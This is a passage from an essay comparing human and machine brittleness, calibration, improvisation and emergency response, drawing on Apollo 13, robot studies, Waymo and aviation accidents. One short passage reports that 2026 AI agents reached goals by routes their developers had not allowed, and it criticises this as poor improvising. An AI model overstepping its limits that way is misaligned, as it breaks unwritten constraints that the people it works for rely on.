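Xu and colleagues brought the comparison closer to the present by reanalyzing the human results from 2021 alongside several families of models. They wanted a common scale for distortions as different as blur and low contrast, so they measured each one by how much trouble it gave people:

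difficulty score = (average on distorted pictures − average on clean pictures) / spread on clean pictures

The averages are of people's accuracy p after conversion to ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The spread is the standard deviation among people looking at clean pictures. A more negative score means a harder distortion. At the hardest levels people were guessing, so comparing their errors with a machine's would have been uninformative.

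On the remaining pictures, no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, came closest. Xu and colleagues also found that several models tended to get different pictures wrong than people did, but when a person and one of these models both got a moderately hard picture wrong, the model chose the same wrong answer nearly as often as a second person would.

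Measuring difficulty by human performance suits the question of whether machines fail where people fail, but it can miss failures that only machines have. On this scale, a change that no person notices counts as no change, even if it ruins a machine's performance.

In one recent test, people and models made the same sort of mistake. *DistortBench* (2026) asked them to name the distortion in an image and judge its severity, instead of naming the object. People identified the type 83.6% of the time but the severity only 69.9%. Vision-language models were also less accurate on severity than on type, and usually judged the distortion to be milder than it was. This similarity doesn't show that people and models failed on the same images.

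### Puzzles in an altered alphabet

Similar disputes arise over tests of reasoning. In a letter-string puzzle, the solver learns that "a b c" changes to "a b d" and has to change "i j k" in the same way. The usual answer is "i j l". Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did at least as well as college students on many such puzzles.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model relied on its familiarity with the ordinary alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), they rearranged some of the letters and showed the new order to the solver. Suppose "d" and "m" trade places. Then "a b c" changes to "a b m", and "j k l" should change to "j k d", because "d" now comes after "l". A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "j k m". People's scores stayed fairly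 steady as Lewis and Mitchell altered more of the alphabet, while those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar sequence, which language models of the time did badly for reasons that have little to do with analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run small programs that could do the counting, it solved the altered puzzles about as well as people. In Firestone's terms, they were saying that Lewis and Mitchell had mistaken poor performance for a lack of competence.

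The reply argues convincingly that GPT-4 could see the analogy, because a program that counts letters doesn't supply the idea of replacing the last one with its successor. But Lewis and Mitchell's result still shows a limit in how robustly the model reasoned on its own, since people did not need a computer to count a few letters. These models are now old. GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of whole games without being told them, so it would be surprising if swapping a few letters still made the best models fail.

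### People get stuck too

People don't adapt to every reasonable change, as the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). He asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 quarts, for example, they could get 100 quarts by filling the largest jar, then pouring off 21 quarts once and 3 quarts twice. He then gave them several more problems that the same method would solve, followed by some that had an easier solution.

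| Jars | Target | Practiced recipe | Easy solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20 | 23 − 3 = 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, which is wrong | 28 − 3 = 25 |

Most people who had practiced the recipe kept using it for the 20 quarts, and many of them failed to get the 25 quarts. People who had not practiced it generally saw the easy solution right away. Practice had made people less likely to think of subtracting 3 from 28. The recipe was much like a shortcut in a trained network, since it had been right every time until the problems changed.

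Expertise doesn't prevent people from getting stuck on a familiar solution. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position with a well-known way to force checkmate and a shorter, less familiar one. The players found the well-known way and said they were looking for something quicker, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares used in the solution they already had. When the researchers altered the position so that the familiar method no longer worked, similar players found the shorter one.

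An expert's advantage can also almost disappear when the material loses its usual order. In an experiment by William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973), a chess master looked at a position from a real game for five seconds and then rebuilt far more of it from memory than a beginner could. When the pieces stood on random squares, the master did no better than the beginner. Later studies with more players found that masters do keep a small advantage on random boards, though it is far smaller than their advantage on real positions.

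People also overgeneralize in everyday life. Ilievski and colleagues compare the false facts that language models make up with human stereotypes, since both extend a pattern to cases it doesn't fit. They add that the errors differ in nature, and that a human expert can easily catch many of the models' mistakes.

So brittleness itself doesn't separate people from machines, since both can lose a great deal of ability when a familiar pattern stops holding. But Luchins found that a small hint helped. When he had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, more of them found the easy solution, though many still did not. The hint was only a reminder to check what they were doing, with no information about the jars. KataGo, the Go program that kept losing to ring attacks, had no way to use such a hint during a game, whereas a language model can at least read one.

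### Whether confidence falls with accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if it is given with little confidence. A person or program is well calibrated if stated confidence matches the success rate, so that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Suppose a model gives every answer with 90% confidence. In a familiar subject, 90% of its answers are right, so its confidence is accurate. In an unfamiliar subject, only 40% are right, but its stated confidence is still 90%, so users get no warning that more of its answers are wrong.

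Margondai and colleagues report that language models have behaved much like this. When researchers asked models how sure they were, the answers clustered between 80% and 100%, regardless of the models' accuracy. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions, the first models' confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by over 70 percentage points. These figures come from older models, so they are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

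One proposed cause of this overconfidence is the way developers train and grade models. Under the usual scoring, a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and abstaining would score higher. If this is the cause, developers could reduce the overconfidence without inventing a new kind of machine.

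Margondai and colleagues also say that human experts typically know the limits of their competence, but they cite no measurements for this. In 1977, however, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were most overconfident on the hardest questions. Models tend to show the same pattern, so on present evidence this looks like a difference in degree.

### Whether a second try helps

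A mistake matters less if whoever made it notices and tries something else. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked several leading models of late 2025 to build a web page for practicing simple chess endings in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with draggable pieces, but they often included impossible positions, such as one where Black is already in check on White's turn.

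Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could see the results and try again, and it had loaded a chess library that could have checked whether each position was legal. After several failures it still kept to the same bad strategy, roughly as Luchins's subjects did with their jars. Mineault and colleagues call this sort of failure alien, because a novice programmer might struggle with the draggable pieces but would at least make sure the page served its purpose. They did not test any novices, though, and they admit that newer models may have overcome this particular problem.

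Broader evidence comes from the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The test is the ratio of the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time to the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work, the ratio is about 0.32. A lower ratio means the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, as it would for someone who learns from early mistakes and corrects them.

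Mineault and colleagues put the ratio at about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, and at 0.04 for people. The table shows what these ratios would imply if success followed a Weibull curve, a standard formula for risks that change over time. In each row, task length is relative to the length at which the person or model succeeds half the time.

| | Ratio | Success on tasks a tenth as long | Success on tasks ten times as long |
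| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant risk of failure | 0.32 | 93% | 0.1% |
| Leading models since GPT-4 | 0.2 | 87% | 3% |
| People | 0.04 | 73% | 21% |

The length of task that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that the newer models make fewer mistakes but aren't much better at recovering from them. They think people recover better because they monitor their own work.

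That may be right, but the low human ratio could also come from differences in skill within the sample. If some people were experts and others lacked the skills for the tasks, the weaker ones would fail even at short tasks and the experts would succeed at long ones. The group would then have a low ratio even if nobody ever corrected a mistake. The 73% in the table fits this explanation fairly well, because people who are good at recovering from mistakes should not have so much trouble with short tasks. A better test would be to give the same people and models a task they had just failed, with and without a hint, and count how many succeeded the second time.

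## Improvisation: acting when no prepared response fits

Trying again is of little use to someone who has nothing different to try. When no prepared response fits, people sometimes improvise, which means they put together a response during the event from what is at hand.

Suppose a cyclist miles from home finds a long split in the side of her tire. A new inner tube would bulge through it and burst. If she remembers a mechanic's advice to line the split with a folded banknote, she is recalling a plan. If she looks through her repair kit for the item meant for splits, she is searching among stored options. If she stuffs in anything she finds and rides off to see whether it holds, she is using random trial. If she phones for a lift, she is using a fallback, a preset action for when someone is unsure. She improvises if she works out that the tube needs something thin and tough behind the split,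 thinks through what she is carrying, and settles on the banknote.

Someone who saw only the repaired tire could not tell whether she had remembered the trick or invented it. The same doubt applies to language models, because their training text describes an enormous number of repairs.

*Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (Atibila, Kamat and Menassa, 2026) separates learning, which handles variations within a known family of tasks, from improvisation, which handles situations where neither demonstrations nor experience gives direct guidance. Improvisation still draws on prior knowledge, so the cyclist has to know that tubes bulge and that banknotes are hard to tear.

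### The steps of improvising

An improviser has to:

1. notice that the plan has failed
2. restate the goal in a way that leaves room for another route
3. see new uses for what is at hand
4. predict what those uses would lead to
5. act
6. correct whatever goes wrong

Prediction saves an improviser the most work. If a spacecraft's storage list has 200 items, there are nearly 65 million ways to pick four of them, even before considering how to put the four together. Nobody could try more than a tiny fraction of these, so an improviser has to reject the rest without trying them, which requires knowing how things behave.

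### Square canisters on Apollo 13

On 13 April 1970, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 on its way to the Moon. Mission controllers at first took the strange readings for an instrument fault. Ken Mattingly, an astronaut who was in the building, told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (2001) that the procedures assumed a spacecraft's structure does not break, because planning for every possible break would never end. Controllers had also trained hard not to be fooled by false readings. Mattingly guessed that they were confused for 10 or 15 minutes. The flight director, Gene Kranz, then pointed out that the commander, Jim Lovell, had heard something and could see material drifting outside, which didn't sound like an instrument fault.

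The crew moved into the lunar module, the craft meant for landing on the Moon. Its air system used canisters of lithium hydroxide to absorb carbon dioxide. *Building an Apollo 13 LiOH Canister Adapter* (Dür and Jones, 2012) reports that the system's two canisters could together support two people for about 30 hours, or 60 person-hours. The crew needed enough for three people for at least four days, or 288 person-hours. The lander's spare canisters were in an outside compartment that nobody could reach. The command module, where the crew normally lived, had plenty of canisters, but they were square and the lander took round ones.

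Ed Smylie, whose division at NASA looked after the crew's equipment, told the Johnson Space Center Oral History Project (1999) that his first idea was to keep the command module's air system running and extend its hoses into the lander. But this would probably have used too much power, because NASA was shutting down the command module to save its batteries for the return to Earth.

The engineers then set a looser goal of getting cabin air to flow through the chemical without having to fit a square canister into a round slot. The lander had a fan that moved air through the astronauts' spacesuit hoses, so a canister could sit in the open cabin with a hose attached.

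They still needed something to attach it with. Mississippi State University's *MSU remembers legacy of Apollo 13 legend, alumnus Ed Smylie* (2025) quotes Smylie on how the team went through the list of everything on board and found duct tape. The tape did its ordinary job, but the other materials did not:

| Item | Usual purpose | Purpose in the adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plastic bag | Wrapping for a moonwalker's water-cooled underwear | An airtight cover joining the canister to the hose |
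| Cue card | A checklist | An arch to hold the bag away from the canister |
| Spacesuit hose | Carrying air to and from a suit | Drawing cabin air through the canister |
| Piece of towel | Drying | A plug for a hole in the canister |

Smylie's team first planned to blow air out through the canister. Somebody suggested sucking it in instead, because the chemical works better in warm, moist air. The engineers predicted that suction would pull the bag down against the canister and block the flow, so they bent a cue card into an arch to hold the bag up.

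Other problems appeared only when people built the device. In *Day 4, part 4*, an annotated transcript of the flight, Woods, Kemppanen and colleagues (2020) explain that duct tape stuck poorly to the canister's Teflon coating, so the crew had to wrap two belts of tape around it, sticky side out, to give the rest of the tape something to stick to.

The canister also had a hole through the middle that let air bypass the chemical. According to NASA's July 1970 report *Apollo 13 LiOH Canister Test*, engineers plugged the hole during a trial in a chamber simulating the lander's cabin. The pressure difference across one canister rose from 0.3 to about 0.8 inches of water, an increase they needed to push enough air through the chemical.

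The trial was unmanned, so the engineers fed carbon dioxide into the chamber to simulate three men breathing. They also required that the crew have all the materials and that the design be simple enough to describe by radio without a misunderstanding. They wanted the result early enough to try something else if the design failed.

About a day and a half after the explosion, the astronaut Joe Kerwin read the instructions up from Houston, and Jack Swigert, Mattingly's replacement, built the first adapter with Lovell's help. The transcript in Dür and Jones shows that this took 48 minutes and that the two men in space had to correct a good deal. Kerwin forgot to mention which way up one strip of tape should go, so Swigert asked. The cue card didn't quite fit, so Swigert trimmed it. He told Lovell that it didn't have to be exact, because it only had to keep the bag from being sucked in. Kerwin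 had explained this, and otherwise Swigert could not have known which errors mattered. The finished arch was too small for the hose to point downward, so he left it lying on its side, and Houston agreed that this would probably work.

The adapter worked quickly. Smylie recalled that carbon dioxide fell from about 7.5 millimeters of mercury to 0.3 in half an hour, while NASA's report gives a fall from 15 to 0.2. Smylie's starting figure fits the radio transcript better, because Houston was planning to switch over at 7.6. When the canisters ran down, one of Smylie's colleagues suggested taping fresh ones onto the old ones, which saved the crew from building two more adapters.

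### How much of it was new

Mattingly said the adapter drew on an earlier training simulation, which he believed was for Apollo 8. The instructors had jammed a cabin fan, and the trainees had taped cut-up plastic bags to the canisters and blown air through them with the spacecraft's vacuum cleaner. During Apollo 13, he said, somebody remembered this and sent for the people who had done it. He estimated that solving the problem took an hour or two. He thought this story was better than the one in the 1995 film *Apollo 13*, in which engineers tip a heap of parts onto a table and invent the adapter from scratch.

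His memory is not consistent, though. In Popular Science's *An Insider Account Of The Hack That Saved Apollo 13*, he placed the simulation on Apollo 9 or 10 and described the trainees using a suit hose, with no vacuum cleaner. Smylie's account doesn't mention a simulation. If the trainees did blow air through the bag, the bag would have inflated instead of collapsing, so at least the arch was probably new. The rest may have been partly recalled and adapted to a different fan and hose.

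Nobody had ever started up a cold command module in flight, on two small batteries and with the instruments off. Mattingly claimed that this was the only thing the team did on Apollo 13 that it had not practiced in some form. John Aaron, an engineer in Mission Control, led the work on a startup procedure. By then the planners were too tired to trust their own work, so they had astronauts who had never seen the procedure try it in a simulator to find wrong or confusingly worded steps. The startup procedure may be a purer case of improvisation than the famous adapter, which Smylie said a second-year engineering student could have come up with. He thought the adapter became famous because everybody can understand a filter.

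The adapter was also a group effort. Smylie counted about 60 people who helped, including 30 or 40 contractors who ran the chamber test. People on the ground designed the adapter, and the astronauts built the one that flew from materials they had on board. Atibila and colleagues cite research that found a similar division of labor on building sites, where a foreman often improvises the new plan and the crew carries it out.

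Apollo 13, the best-known example of improvisation, hardly qualifies if improvisation means one person inventing something without preparation, so a machine should not have to meet that standard either. A fairer standard is whether the machine can combine things it already knows into a response that it did not already have.

### Why people miss uses

In *On Problem-Solving* (1945), the psychologist Karl Duncker described giving people candles, tacks, small boxes and other objects, and asking them to fix the candles to a door at eye level. The solution is to tack a box to the door and stand a candle on it. All seven people who got empty boxes found this solution, but only three of the seven whose boxes were full of tacks and other materials did. These groups were very small, but Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with more people in 1952 and found a similar gap.

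Psychologists call this functional fixedness, a difficulty in seeing a new use for an object when you have its usual use in mind. The full boxes were as visible and as strong as the empty ones, but people saw them as containers, so they didn't think of using them as shelves.

Roitblat's *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence* describes a related problem that Norman Maier studied in 1931. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and the task is to tie them together. The room contains a table, a wrench, a screwdriver and a lighter. The solution is to tie a tool to one string as a weight, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other string.

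Roitblat contrasts such insight problems with path problems, like getting out of a maze, in which the solver knows the possible moves and can usually tell whether she is getting closer. In an insight problem, she may see no sign of progress until she has almost finished. Trying things at random works especially poorly here, because a wrong attempt reveals little about what to try next.

People also avoid objects they have just used for something else. In 1951, Herbert Birch and Herbert Rabinowitz had people complete an electrical circuit with either a switch or a relay before trying the two-string problem. Both objects were then available, and either would have worked as a weight, but most people chose the one they had not just used.

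Young children seem to suffer less from fixedness. Tim German and Margaret Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to Functional Fixedness in Young Children*, asked children aged five to seven to help a toy character reach a high shelf, which they could do by using a box as a support. Six- and seven-year-olds took longer to think of this if they had first seen the box used as a container, but five-year-olds did not. One explanation is that older children have a firmer idea of what an object is for.

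That doesn't make five-year-olds better improvisers. In *Making Tools Isn't Child's Play*, Sarah Beck and colleagues (2011) gave children a pipe cleaner to get a small bucket out of a tube. Three- to five-year-olds consistently failed to think of bending the pipe cleaner into a hook, though even the youngest could do it easily after a demonstration. Eight-year-olds did about as well as adults. Knowing the ordinary uses of objects may therefore make some solutions harder to see while making others possible.

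The Apollo 13 crew also missed a chance to improvise. The powered-down spacecraft was bitterly cold, and the astronauts had spacesuits on board that Mattingly described as miserably hot, but nobody put one on for warmth. He couldn't remember anyone on the ground even discussing the crew's temperature, though they talked constantly about the equipment's. Fred Haise, one of the three astronauts, later told him that they had been too cold and tired to think of such things.

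### A robot with a broken leg

A machine that recovers from damage appears to improvise. In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015), Antoine Cully, Jeff Clune, Danesh Tarapore and Jean-Baptiste Mouret damaged a six-legged robot in several ways, including by removing a leg. The robot usually found a new way to walk in under two minutes.

Most of the work came earlier. Before the robot took a step, a computer tried out millions of gaits on a simulated, undamaged robot and kept about 13,000 of them. It arranged them in a map according to how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and recorded how fast each gait was. The damaged robot then tried gaits from the map. To choose the next one, the program looked for the highest value of

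predicted speed + κ × uncertainty

where κ is a small number that sets how much the program favors gaits it knows little about. After each trial, it revised its predictions for that gait and for similar ones. It stopped when the best measured speed was at least 90% of the highest speed it still expected from any gait.

For example, using invented figures and ignoring uncertainty, suppose the map predicts 0.30 meters per second for gait A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C. The robot tries A and reaches only 0.05, because A relies on the broken leg. B uses the legs in much the same way, so its prediction falls to 0.10. C uses them differently, so its prediction falls only to 0.24. The robot then tries C and reaches 0.23. That is more than 90% of 0.24, so it stops. It has found a gait that suits its injury without working out which leg is broken.

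In terms of the steps above, the robot made useful predictions, acted and corrected itself. It detected the damage only as a drop in speed. The researchers had fixed the goal, and the robot did not have to find a new use for anything. By the definition used here, it was searching stored options, though very efficiently. A cyclist who knew 13,000 repair methods and had a good sense of which were similar would seldom need to improvise either.

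The researchers expected one region of the map, for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground, to stay empty. But the search found a gait in which the robot flips onto its back and crawls on its elbows. No person had prepared that response. It was inventive, but it wasn't improvised, because the search had found it by trial in simulation long before any emergency.

### Household problems and escape rooms

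Language models can attempt the steps that the walking robot skipped. *MacGyver: Are Large Language Models Creative Problem Solvers?* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2024) tested them on more than 1,600 everyday problems that call for unusual uses of objects. GPT-4 helped write the problems, some of which had no solution, and people checked them.

People and models failed in different ways. People did well on familiar kinds of problem but struggled when a problem needed specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions, such as making an object reach farther than it could. They were therefore fairly good at suggesting new uses for objects but poor at predicting whether those uses would work. Their results improved when the researchers had them check each step for feasibility, or list possible uses for every object before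 choosing. But the researchers devised those procedures, so they deserve part of the credit for the improvement.

The test also left out most of what saved Apollo 13. The model only wrote an answer and couldn't handle the materials, so it could not discover that tape slides off Teflon. An engineer limited to one written answer might have forgotten to plug the hole. The problem also listed the available objects, so the model didn't have to work out what counted as a tool, whereas the list Smylie's team had covered a whole spacecraft.

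In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models*, Mengdi Xu, Peide Huang and colleagues (2023) connected a language model to robots. They gave the system a task, a written description of the objects around it, a set of ready-made movements, and a program structure that told the model to look for the features that mattered. A four-legged robot that had to cross from one sofa to another pushed a surfboard over the gap and walked across. The model generated the plan, including the new use for the surfboard.

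Escape rooms test longer chains of improvisation, since the player has to find out what the problem is before solving it. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) put language models in text versions of such games, where objects have to be combined in unusual ways. Without hints, the models completed only about 15% of a game on average. An agent with two added modules, one that proposed new uses for each tool and another that kept track of unsolved problems, needed up to 40% fewer steps and hints.

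All these results predate the current models and almost certainly understate what the best ones can do. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games on its own, which covers much of what *EscapeBench* found difficult for models. That leaves open how well models can improvise with physical objects. A game has exact rules and a wrong move usually does little harm, whereas tape can peel an hour after somebody has checked it.

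### Robots and agents since 2025

Robots have progressed more slowly. Atibila and colleagues sorted 214 articles on construction robots, published between 2010 and 2025, by how much people and robots could improvise together. Most were at the lower levels, where a person controls the robot, or the robot adjusts its grip and path within a familiar task. Atibila and colleagues describe improvisation on building sites as still predominantly human. The review covers only what researchers chose to study, so it could miss abilities that nobody tested. But its findings match the failures of robot arms in rearranged scenes, where a model reaches for a missing bottle without detecting that its plan has failed.

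Software agents are better placed to improvise, because they can act, read the result and revise the plan. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, agree that agents using tools really revise in response to what happens. But they argue that agents show only the outward signs of other parts of intelligent work, such as recognizing a badly posed problem, and that no agent frames the problem it is solving.

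This criticism is serious if framing means deciding which problems are worth solving, but improvisation requires less. Smylie didn't choose his problem either, since an explosion caused it. He and his colleagues replaced the goal "make it fit" with "make the air flow". Experiments could test whether agents can do this, and nothing in their design obviously rules it out.

In 2026, AI agents reached some of their goals in ways their developers had neither planned nor allowed. These cases make it hard to argue that an AI system only carries out responses that somebody prepared for it.

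They are poor examples of improvising *well*, though. The Apollo engineers looked for a new solution within their limits on power, materials and time. A person who asks a colleague to get a document from a locked office expects him to find the key or the owner, and would be alarmed if he broke down the door. An improviser has to work out which limits, often unwritten, still apply when the plan no longer works.

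### Whether machines can improvise

Someone who believes machines cannot improvise might reply that the new route was in the training data. A model trained on millions of accounts of people getting around obstacles may just be recalling one. This suspicion is often fair, and the model's own explanation won't remove it. Richardson and colleagues review evidence that the reasoning a model writes down often did not produce its answer.

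But the reply is too broad if it counts every use of past knowledge as recall, because it would then imply that Smylie's team invented nothing. The team already knew that suction collapses a bag and that lithium hydroxide works better in warm air. They combined these facts to make a canister, a hose and a cue card work together, though nobody had designed them to. If a model combines familiar facts in a way that no training example did, it has done the same sort of thing, however much it learned beforehand.

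Experimenters could distinguish memorization from understanding by changing a detail that ought to matter, as with the robot arms that ignored a request for tomato sauce. If a model recommends the banknote for a split tire, they could tell it that the split is as long as a hand, or that the only banknotes are soaked through. A model that had only memorized the trick would probably still recommend the banknote, while one that understood why it works would look for something longer or drier, such as a strip cut from a plastic bottle. The same test would work on people, some of whom would fail.

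On present evidence, software agents can improvise, but most robots still largely cannot. Machines have done each of the six steps in at least one case, though researchers often supplied the goal, the list of objects or the method of search. The remaining differences between humans and machines look like differences in degree. They concern how far the needed response is from anything the system has met and how much of the work people did in advance. Restating the goal is the most likely exception, because so few tests leave that step to the machine.

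## Emergencies: little time, high stakes and no fitting script

The engineers who designed the air filter for Apollo 13 had more than a day, but a pilot whose engines stop just after takeoff may have three minutes. An emergency is a situation with high stakes and little time in which normal operation cannot continue, so a decent response now is often more useful than an excellent one later.

An emergency is foreseen if somebody thought of that kind of event beforehand and prepared a response, such as a checklist, a drill or software. It is unforeseen if nobody thought of it or if the prepared response doesn't fit. A foreseen emergency can still take people by surprise. Airlines prepare for engine fires, for example, but no pilot knows when one will break out, and the pilot still has to realize what is happening. Whether an emergency is foreseen also depends on its scale. A restaurant may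 have a plan for a cook who falls ill but none for losing every cook on the same evening.

### Landing without a pilot

Machines can handle foreseen emergencies very well. The electronics company Garmin makes Autoland, a system that takes over a small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can switch itself on. It then chooses a suitable airport, announces the planned landing by radio, flies there and lands.

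On 20 December 2025, a Super King Air 200 with two pilots on board suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado (McMillin, *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*). *Flying* magazine reports that the plane was at 23,000 feet, where people without extra oxygen can pass out within minutes. Garmin's Autoland system activated automatically and landed the plane at an airport near Denver, and nobody was hurt. *King Air Magazine* quotes Garmin confirming that this was the system's first use in an emergency.

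Both pilots were conscious, though. According to Heise's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. They could presumably have landed the plane themselves. One landing is also too few to give a success rate. But Autoland worked as designed, in conditions that can quickly dull a pilot's judgment but don't affect a computer that way.

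### Robotaxis in ordinary traffic

Driving is full of small foreseen emergencies, such as a child running into the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities, and its crash record is the best large body of evidence on how machines handle such moments. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Waymo researchers found that over 56.7 million miles, the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo gave a figure of 88% for San Francisco at a city hearing in March 2026.

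Waymo produced both figures, and they have other limits:

- In a filing with its state regulator, Waymo describes its human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so they reveal nothing about freeways.
- Americans die in crashes at a rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, so people driving 56.7 million miles would have caused less than one death on average. The study therefore could not show much about deaths.
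- Many of the cars are empty. Hatlestad (2026), in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, an opinion piece by a climate campaigner, says that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger on board. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the count of injuries even if the driving is no better.

These limits are unlikely to account for a gap as large as 85%, so Waymo's cars probably do cause fewer serious injuries on city streets. But a robotaxi that stops in the road and delays an ambulance isn't counted as a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found the cars pose fewer of the usual risks but create new trouble for emergency crews.

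### How fire commanders decide

People in emergencies also rely heavily on preparation, much of it in the form of experience. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986), the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents. At about 80% of 156 decision points, the commanders recognized the situation as a familiar type and took the action that went with it, rather than comparing options as the researchers had expected.

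Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. When a commander recognizes a type of fire, she knows what to look out for, what she can hope to achieve, what should happen next and what people usually do. If she has time, she imagines carrying out the usual action. If she sees a problem, she adjusts the plan or imagines another one. She needs only the first plan that will work, even if it isn't the best.

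So in most emergencies experts match a new case to old ones, much as critics of AI say machines do. But the commanders also had expectations, which could alert them when a case didn't fit. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein tells of a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what looked like a simple kitchen fire. It didn't die down as it should have, and the living room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. The floor collapsed soon after, because the real fire was in a basement he didn't know about.

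The lieutenant had no pattern for this fire, but he noticed that the pattern he was using did not fit, and he had a safe fallback. Klein collected his evidence after the events, so the commanders may have forgotten options they briefly considered. People also remember a hunch that saved lives more easily than one that made a crew leave a building unnecessarily.

### Practiced emergencies that come unannounced

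Airline pilots practice emergencies in simulators, usually in a standard form that they expect. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well this training works in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them three problems they had practiced, including an engine failure on takeoff and a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift, so the pilot has to lower the nose.

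The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the problems came in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied a great deal when the same problems came unexpectedly. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) similarly found that 20 airline pilots had more trouble following the steps for recovering from a stall when it surprised them than when they expected it.

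Both groups were small. The pilots also faced no real danger in the simulator, and real danger may well have a larger effect. They had learned the right response, but the training session itself was part of what prompted it. This resembles a shortcut in a trained network, and the obvious remedy in both cases is to make the training more varied and less predictable.

### Two flights in 2009

The accidents of US Airways Flight 1549 and Air France Flight 447 happened less than five months apart. The details below come from the official investigations by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States and the BEA in France.

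| | US Airways 1549 | Air France 447 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What failed | Nearly all thrust, after geese entered both engines | The speed readings, after ice crystals blocked the sensors |
| Height at the time | About 2,800 feet | 35,000 feet |
| Time until the plane hit the water | About 3½ minutes | About 4½ minutes |
| Prepared response | A checklist written for much greater heights | A procedure for unreliable speed readings |
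| Automatic protection against stalling | Working | Lost |
| Deaths | 0 of 155 people | All 228 people |

The checklist for losing both engines assumed the aircraft was cruising at high altitude, with plenty of time to restart them. Flight 1549's first officer got through only about a third of it. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, started a small backup generator long before the checklist called for it, which kept the plane's electrical systems running. He considered two airports but landed on the Hudson River.

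The investigators later had pilots try to reach an airport in a simulator. Those who turned back immediately succeeded in about half of the attempts. One pilot waited 35 seconds before turning back, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the situation, and crashed. Sullenberger's choice therefore looks right given the time he had, even though he might have reached a runway if he had turned back immediately.

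In theory, Flight 447's emergency was easier to handle. The autopilot disconnected when the speed readings became inconsistent, but the aircraft was still flying normally, and the procedure was to hold a set angle and engine power. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed about 3,000 feet and stalled. The speed readings returned within about a minute and a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never recognized the stall.

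The warning system made things harder. Its computers treated very low speed readings as invalid and silenced the warning, so it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The BEA also found that neither copilot had been trained to fly the plane by hand at high altitude or to use the unreliable-speed procedure there.

Sullenberger's crew survived an emergency that the checklist did not fit, while the Air France crew died in one that had a procedure. The main difference seems to be how easily each crew could tell what had happened. Sullenberger could hear and feel that the engines had lost power, but the Air France pilots were flying at night with instruments that disagreed. A simple program that held the plane's angle and power from before the failure would very likely have kept it in the air.

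Flight 1549 was also partly a success for machines. In the last seconds Sullenberger pulled his control stick all the way back, and the software kept the plane from stalling. The crew of Flight 447 didn't have that protection when they needed it, because the software had lost the speed data it depended on.

### The San Francisco blackout

On the day of the Autoland landing, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, the streets jammed, and many of Waymo's cars stopped at or in the middle of intersections.

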